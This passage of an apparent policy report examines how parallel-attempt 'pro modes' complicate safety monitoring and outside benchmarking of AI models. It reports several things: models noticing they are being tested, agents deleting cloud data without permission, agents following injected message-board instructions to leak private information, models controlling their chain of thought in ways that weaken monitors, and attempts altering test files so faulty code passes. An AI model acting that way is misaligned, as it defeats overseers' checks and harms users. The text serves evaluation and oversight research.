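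Behavior can also change with the amount of reasoning, even within a single run. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 41.1% of the time at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so test results for the same weights can be less trustworthy at one setting than at another.

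Some actions cause harm even if the system later discards the attempt, because selecting a different attempt can't undo them. OpenAI simulated how Astra would behave on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for serious misbehavior, which includes deleting cloud data without permission. If a pro mode made eight independent attempts at each task and all of them could act on real systems, about 0.5% of tasks would involve at least one such action. A pro mode could avoid the problem by running each attempt in an isolated copy of the workspace, or by letting attempts read but not change anything.

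Other behavior can appear only when several instances of a model work at once. In internal testing, OpenAI noticed that agents working for the same user sometimes communicated with one another, and it says none of its measurements capture how often this happens. The closest one tests whether a model that finds a message board during a browsing task follows messages urging it to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did. An agent that follows strangers' instructions might also follow bad suggestions from another attempt, so the results are relevant to products whose attempts exchange messages, as they do in ultra and probably in Grok 4 Heavy.

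### Monitoring the attempts that customers don't see

A monitor could catch some of this behavior if it reads every attempt. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's tool use should include attempts that a pro mode later discards. The monitor reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, works in real time and can intervene if it detects something severe. The monitor doesn't have to wait for the system to choose an answer, so it offers some protection against harmful actions by discarded attempts.

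The Next Web reports that safety monitoring adds 20% to the computation OpenAI needs. If the computation for monitoring grows in proportion to the amount of text, monitoring eight attempts takes about eight times as much as monitoring one. A company that wanted to save money could check only the final answer. This would keep dangerous text from the customer but would not stop an earlier attempt from doing damage with a tool.

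When attempts only write text, discarded text matters less because the customer never sees it. It can still influence an aggregator. OpenAI could also learn from it that a prompt had got past the model's refusals, but only if a monitor reads it, and OpenAI has not confirmed that one does for GPT-5.5 Pro.

Splitting the work into many attempts may also make each one harder to monitor. OpenAI's tests found that monitors generally do better when the model's chain of thought is longer, and that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in short chains. Asked to follow rules about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 61% of chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16% for Sol. One chain of 80,000 tokens might therefore be easier to monitor than 80 chains of 1,000 tokens each. This difference would matter most when developers combine pro mode with low reasoning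 effort, as they can do now.

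## How undisclosed methods complicate outside evaluation

Anyone who pays for a pro mode can test it, so outsiders could supply some of the results that system cards leave out, and a few organizations have tried. But evaluators who don't know how a system produced its answers have trouble comparing the system with others, repeating the test later, and explaining the results.

### Comparing systems that use unequal computation

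Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on 48 problems from Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%. The previous record was 19%, held by Gemini 3 Pro, which is Google's standard model despite its name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 without pro mode scored 17% at its highest reasoning effort.

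OpenAI is therefore 12 points ahead if its pro mode is compared with Google's standard model, but one problem behind if the two standard models are compared. Gemini 3 Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison for GPT-5.2 Pro, but even then, nobody outside the two companies could tell whether the systems had used similar amounts of computation.

ARC Prize deals with this by plotting each system's score against its cost per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that intelligence means solving problems efficiently, not just solving them. These are four results on its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the first two from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* and the others from Salis:

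| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | $1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | $16.41 |

A ranking by score shows only that each Pro version beats its standard version. A plot of score against cost also shows how much more the Pro version costs for that gain. GPT-5.2 Pro costs eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scores 1.3 points higher. GPT-5.4 Pro costs nearly 11 times as much as GPT-5.4, but it eliminates about a third of the failures. OpenAI released the standard GPT-5.4 three months after GPT-5.2 Pro, and it scored almost 20 points higher at a tenth of the cost.

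The plots have limits. The benchmark allows two answers per puzzle, and each of a pro mode's two answers may already draw on several attempts. The horizontal axis shows retail prices, which for the older pro models included an unknown markup. Some systems had no price when ARC Prize tested them. It estimated that a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $44.26 per task on the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and according to its leaderboard, some provisional costs are based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices.

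Epoch AI tried a comparison that doesn't depend on price. According to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI keeps to itself, or 18 of the 48 in total. Epoch AI then ran standard GPT-5.4 another ten times at extra-high effort. The standard model solved 38% of the problems, also 18, in at least one of those runs.

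GPT-5.4 Pro gave as many correct answers as a perfect selector would have found among ten standard attempts. If it only chose among ten such attempts, it must have picked a correct answer every time there was one. It may instead make more attempts or combine them, or its score may owe a little to luck. The 18 problems it solved were also not the same 18 that the standard runs solved between them. One of the standard runs solved a problem that no model had solved before, including GPT-5.4 Pro, so GPT-5.4 Pro must have solved at least one that all ten standard runs missed.

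### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

A disagreement about GPT-6 Astra, which didn't involve a pro mode, shows how much the software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a human. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI used its own harness for Astra.

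ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. These are four of the levels, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

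The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the model's own notes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July, when Sol got its low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out each game again before every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. ChatGPT and Codex do neither, and OpenAI recommends using its products' settings to compare models.

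ARC Prize thinks both harnesses are useful because the standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% is misleading because the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The issue has come up again with a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports reached 100%, but only with the provider's adapter.

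The table also shows that computation is hard to hold constant. With either harness, Astra cost less at maximum effort than with no reasoning effort, presumably because better planning wastes fewer turns. Effort changed the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the other.

ARC Prize could explain the 37-point gap because it controlled both harnesses and has published its testing code. In a pro mode, the corresponding software runs on the company's servers, so an evaluator could measure an equally large gap between standard and pro mode without being able to find the cause.

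### Repeating a test

A company can change the number of attempts or the selector without changing the product's name. OpenAI's API offers some protection, because customers can request a dated version of GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI says such versions are meant to keep "performance and behavior" consistent, which should cover the software around the model as well as the weights. Since GPT-5.6, however, pro has been a setting rather than a separate model, so it no longer has its own dated name. OpenAI doesn't say whether pro mode would always use a dated version of the underlying model in the same way.

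Chat products are harder to evaluate. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after API requests kept timing out. Customers can't select last December's version on the website, so nobody can repeat that test on exactly the same system. OpenAI warns that the scores in its Astra announcement may differ slightly from what ChatGPT would produce, because the instructions and available tools are different.

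Two runs can give different results even when the product has not changed. Researchers tested GPT-5 Pro on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* once in the web app and once through the API, with different harnesses. It solved six of the 48 problems each time, but only four of them in both runs. If chance decided which run solved each of the four problems solved only once, the totals had a three-in-eight chance of matching. A gap of two problems, or about four percentage points, would have been ordinary, so a small change to the product would be very hard to detect this way.

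Companies sometimes publish scores from settings they don't sell. TNW reports that the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found five altered figures. One change raised Sol's score on a test of exploiting recent software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol, and the company told Fortune that it was looking into reverting the change. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also checked the system card for details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test and found that the card did not give the number of questions.

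ARC Prize's testing policy sets much stricter rules for independent developers who want their community leaderboard scores verified. They must publish the full solution and provide a notebook that runs with one click. They may still call commercial APIs, so a fully published solution could depend on a pro mode that nobody outside the company that runs it can inspect.

### Explaining a result

An evaluator who gets one answer from a pro mode may not be able to tell whether the system reasoned well, got lucky, found a shortcut or picked the one good attempt out of many.

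The FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved include one that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI looked into the solution and found that the system had apparently located a 2011 preprint and used it to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. The benchmark permits web searches, so this wasn't cheating, but the solution is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than it first seemed.

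Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro made eight attempts at this problem. If all eight found the preprint, standard GPT-5.4 would probably find it too. If only one did, the system needed a lucky search and a selector that picked that attempt. The two cases would lead to different predictions about the next problem, but evaluators can't tell from the final answer which one occurred.

Cheating is harder to interpret when an evaluator sees only the final answer. If a model makes eight attempts at a programming test, one might alter the test files so that its faulty program passes. A selector that picks the attempt that passes the most tests would choose that one over seven honest failures. With a record of all eight, an evaluator could see that one attempt cheated and that the selector chose it. With only the final answer, the evaluator might miss the cheating or conclude that the model always cheats.

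Parallel attempts can also make an unreliable model look reliable. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, eight independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 57% of the time. A pro mode with a good selector would then solve the problem more often than not, even though a single attempt fails 90% of the time. The difference matters when an evaluator wants to predict how the model would do on a long task in which nothing checks the intermediate steps.

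Outside evaluators can still run some checks without knowing how a pro mode works. For example, Epoch AI could check whether OpenAI's models had an advantage on the 28 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems for which OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has the solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of these, compared with 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI withholds, and GPT-5.4 Pro showed the same pattern.

### What the tests cost

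One of the few outside results on dangerous-capability testing of a pro mode came about by accident. Parv Mahajan, who later criticized the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, and his colleagues were evaluating the safety of the open model Kimi K2.5. They meant to include GPT-5.2 Thinking for comparison, but Claude Opus 4.6, which was helping with the runs, selected GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake. The team spent $6,000 testing it on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. Pro's price per token was 12 times the standard price, so the intended run would have cost about $500 for the same number of billed tokens.

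The scores were higher than the team expected. On Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench about interpreting scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for published safety results to check this against and found none. Repeating the test five times to measure the variation between runs would have cost another $30,000.

Mahajan and a co-author recommend that an existing organization assign one to three people to test new systems soon after release. They consider cost the main obstacle but report that some funders are interested.

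Cost is a problem for larger organizations too. The 12 runs in ARC Prize's full table for Astra come to about $359,000 at list prices, and each run exceeded the testing policy's $10,000 limit. If Astra's pro mode used five times as many tokens, one run with the Provider Adapter harness at high effort would cost about $94,000. AI companies sometimes donate API credits, and ARC Prize says donors have no influence over testing.

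High costs also make the results less reliable. ARC Prize reports a single run, not an average of several. That is understandable at these prices, but it means the most expensive systems get the fewest repetitions, even though hidden changes and lucky attempts make repetition especially useful for them.

A pro mode may not work with an evaluator's software either. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.4 Pro does not support the company's code interpreter, its hosted command line or its option for answers in a fixed format. An evaluator whose tests depend on one of these would have to change the software to test Pro, which would make the Pro score harder to compare with the standard model's.

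### Who tests pro modes

ARC Prize and Epoch AI have both tested several generations of OpenAI's pro modes. They treat each mode as a product that takes a question and returns an answer, and report its score under its own name.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on quality, speed and price, has a page for each pro product but few results. Its page *GPT-5.5 Pro* has no score on its Intelligence Index and no cost or time per task. Its Japanese-language page *GPT-5.4 Proの知能、性能、料金の分析* has none of these for GPT-5.4 Pro.

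This casts doubt on a result mentioned earlier. *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price* credits GPT-5.4 Pro with 57 points on that index at a cost of $2,950, but those figures probably belong to standard GPT-5.4. The names are so similar that even specialist publications can confuse the two products. If the figures are for the standard model, they can't be used to judge whether Pro was worth its price.

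Artificial Analysis would need to make some changes to its usual method to suit a pro mode. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company promises to test all models under identical conditions. It generally counts only the first answer and calculates costs from the token counts that providers report. With a pro mode, the first answer may come from several attempts, and the reported token counts may not reveal them.

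Organizations that test models before release seem to have mainly tested standard settings. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can act on their own, tested gpt-5-thinking before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's summaries of outside tests of GPT-5.5 don't mention the pro mode. Evaluators may have had access to it without using it, but the system card includes no outside safety results for this mode, the strongest setting OpenAI sells.

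### What an evaluator would need

Five pieces of information would solve most of these problems:

| Information | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts, or the rule that determines it | Compare pro mode with the same number of standard attempts |
| Type of selector or aggregator | Design questions on which it is likely to fail |
| Tokens used by every internal call | Compare systems at equal computation |
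| Version of the whole system, including the selector | Repeat a test and recognize a change |
| Discarded attempts | Separate luck, cheating and selection |

OpenAI already provides part of this information. Since GPT-5.6, it has reported and billed the total tokens used to produce a pro answer, but it doesn't break that total down by attempt. It could add the number of attempts and a version label to the same response. It could also explain in one sentence of its documentation whether the system uses a vote, a scoring model or an aggregator.

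The discarded attempts from a few hundred test prompts would be enough for an evaluator to estimate how often attempts disagree, how often one involves cheating, and which kinds the selector tends to choose. The evaluator wouldn't need the discarded attempts from every customer's request.

Keeping attempts for this purpose can conflict with keeping test puzzles out of training data. ARC Prize requires companies to delete its semi-private puzzles after a test so that future models can't train on them. For a pro mode, the company would have to delete every discarded attempt as well as the final answer, since each one may restate the puzzle and contain a solution. The company can meet both needs by sending the attempts to the evaluator and then deleting its own copies.

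### New forms of access

Two arrangements from autumn 2026 could give a few evaluators more of this information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. In principle, this access could include the software that runs parallel attempts and the records of attempts it discards. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

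OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and could examine the selector behind pro mode only if that scope includes it. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could establish whether safety results from the standard setting also apply to a pro mode, without making its design public. For example, an assessor could confirm that pro mode refuses dangerous requests at least as often as the standard setting, without disclosing why. The arrangements would be much less useful to Epoch AI or ARC Prize, which need the number of attempts and the version to interpret their own tests, or to a small team like Mahajan's.

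### Legal duties

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering a new pro mode that uses existing weights. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company sends regulators a report on the risks of each of its most capable models. It must update the report if it has reason to think its case for accepting those risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include a material change in capabilities caused by more inference compute, so a pro mode could require an update even if the weights stay the same. Under the code, tests should also bring out as much capability as a realistic attacker could. An attacker can buy access to a pro mode, which is a good argument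 for including it in those tests.

The company makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if one is needed to address the risks. The code may therefore lead to more testing of pro modes without helping outside evaluators.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, and running the same weights eight times doesn't increase that amount. A company could reasonably argue that a pro mode that works this way is not a modified model. The argument would be weaker for a product like Gemini 2.5 Deep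 Think, which Google trained further.

California's SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model meets that description, so a company could state there whether a new inference setting counts. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to take effect in January 2027 and will probably leave the same uncertainty, because it follows SB 53 closely.

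### The developers' objections

OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 also applies to tests of pro modes. If evaluators force every system to use the same software and amount of computation, they may measure something that no customer uses. This is a good reason to test a pro mode exactly as the company sells it, but the comparison at equal computation is still worth making because a customer who could run the standard setting eight times would want both results. ARC Prize's solution of publishing two labelled scores would work here too.

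Companies also argue that small differences between scores are normal. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said all of these can still be changing in the last hours before a launch. Chen suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. If they did the same for changes to a pro mode, evaluators would know when an old result no longer describes the product.

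Competitors would gain most from discarded attempts and the details of a trained selector, but evaluators already handle confidential material. ARC Prize, for example, signs confidentiality agreements with companies whose models it tests. A company could share both with evaluators under similar agreements, and publish the number of attempts, the general method and the version.
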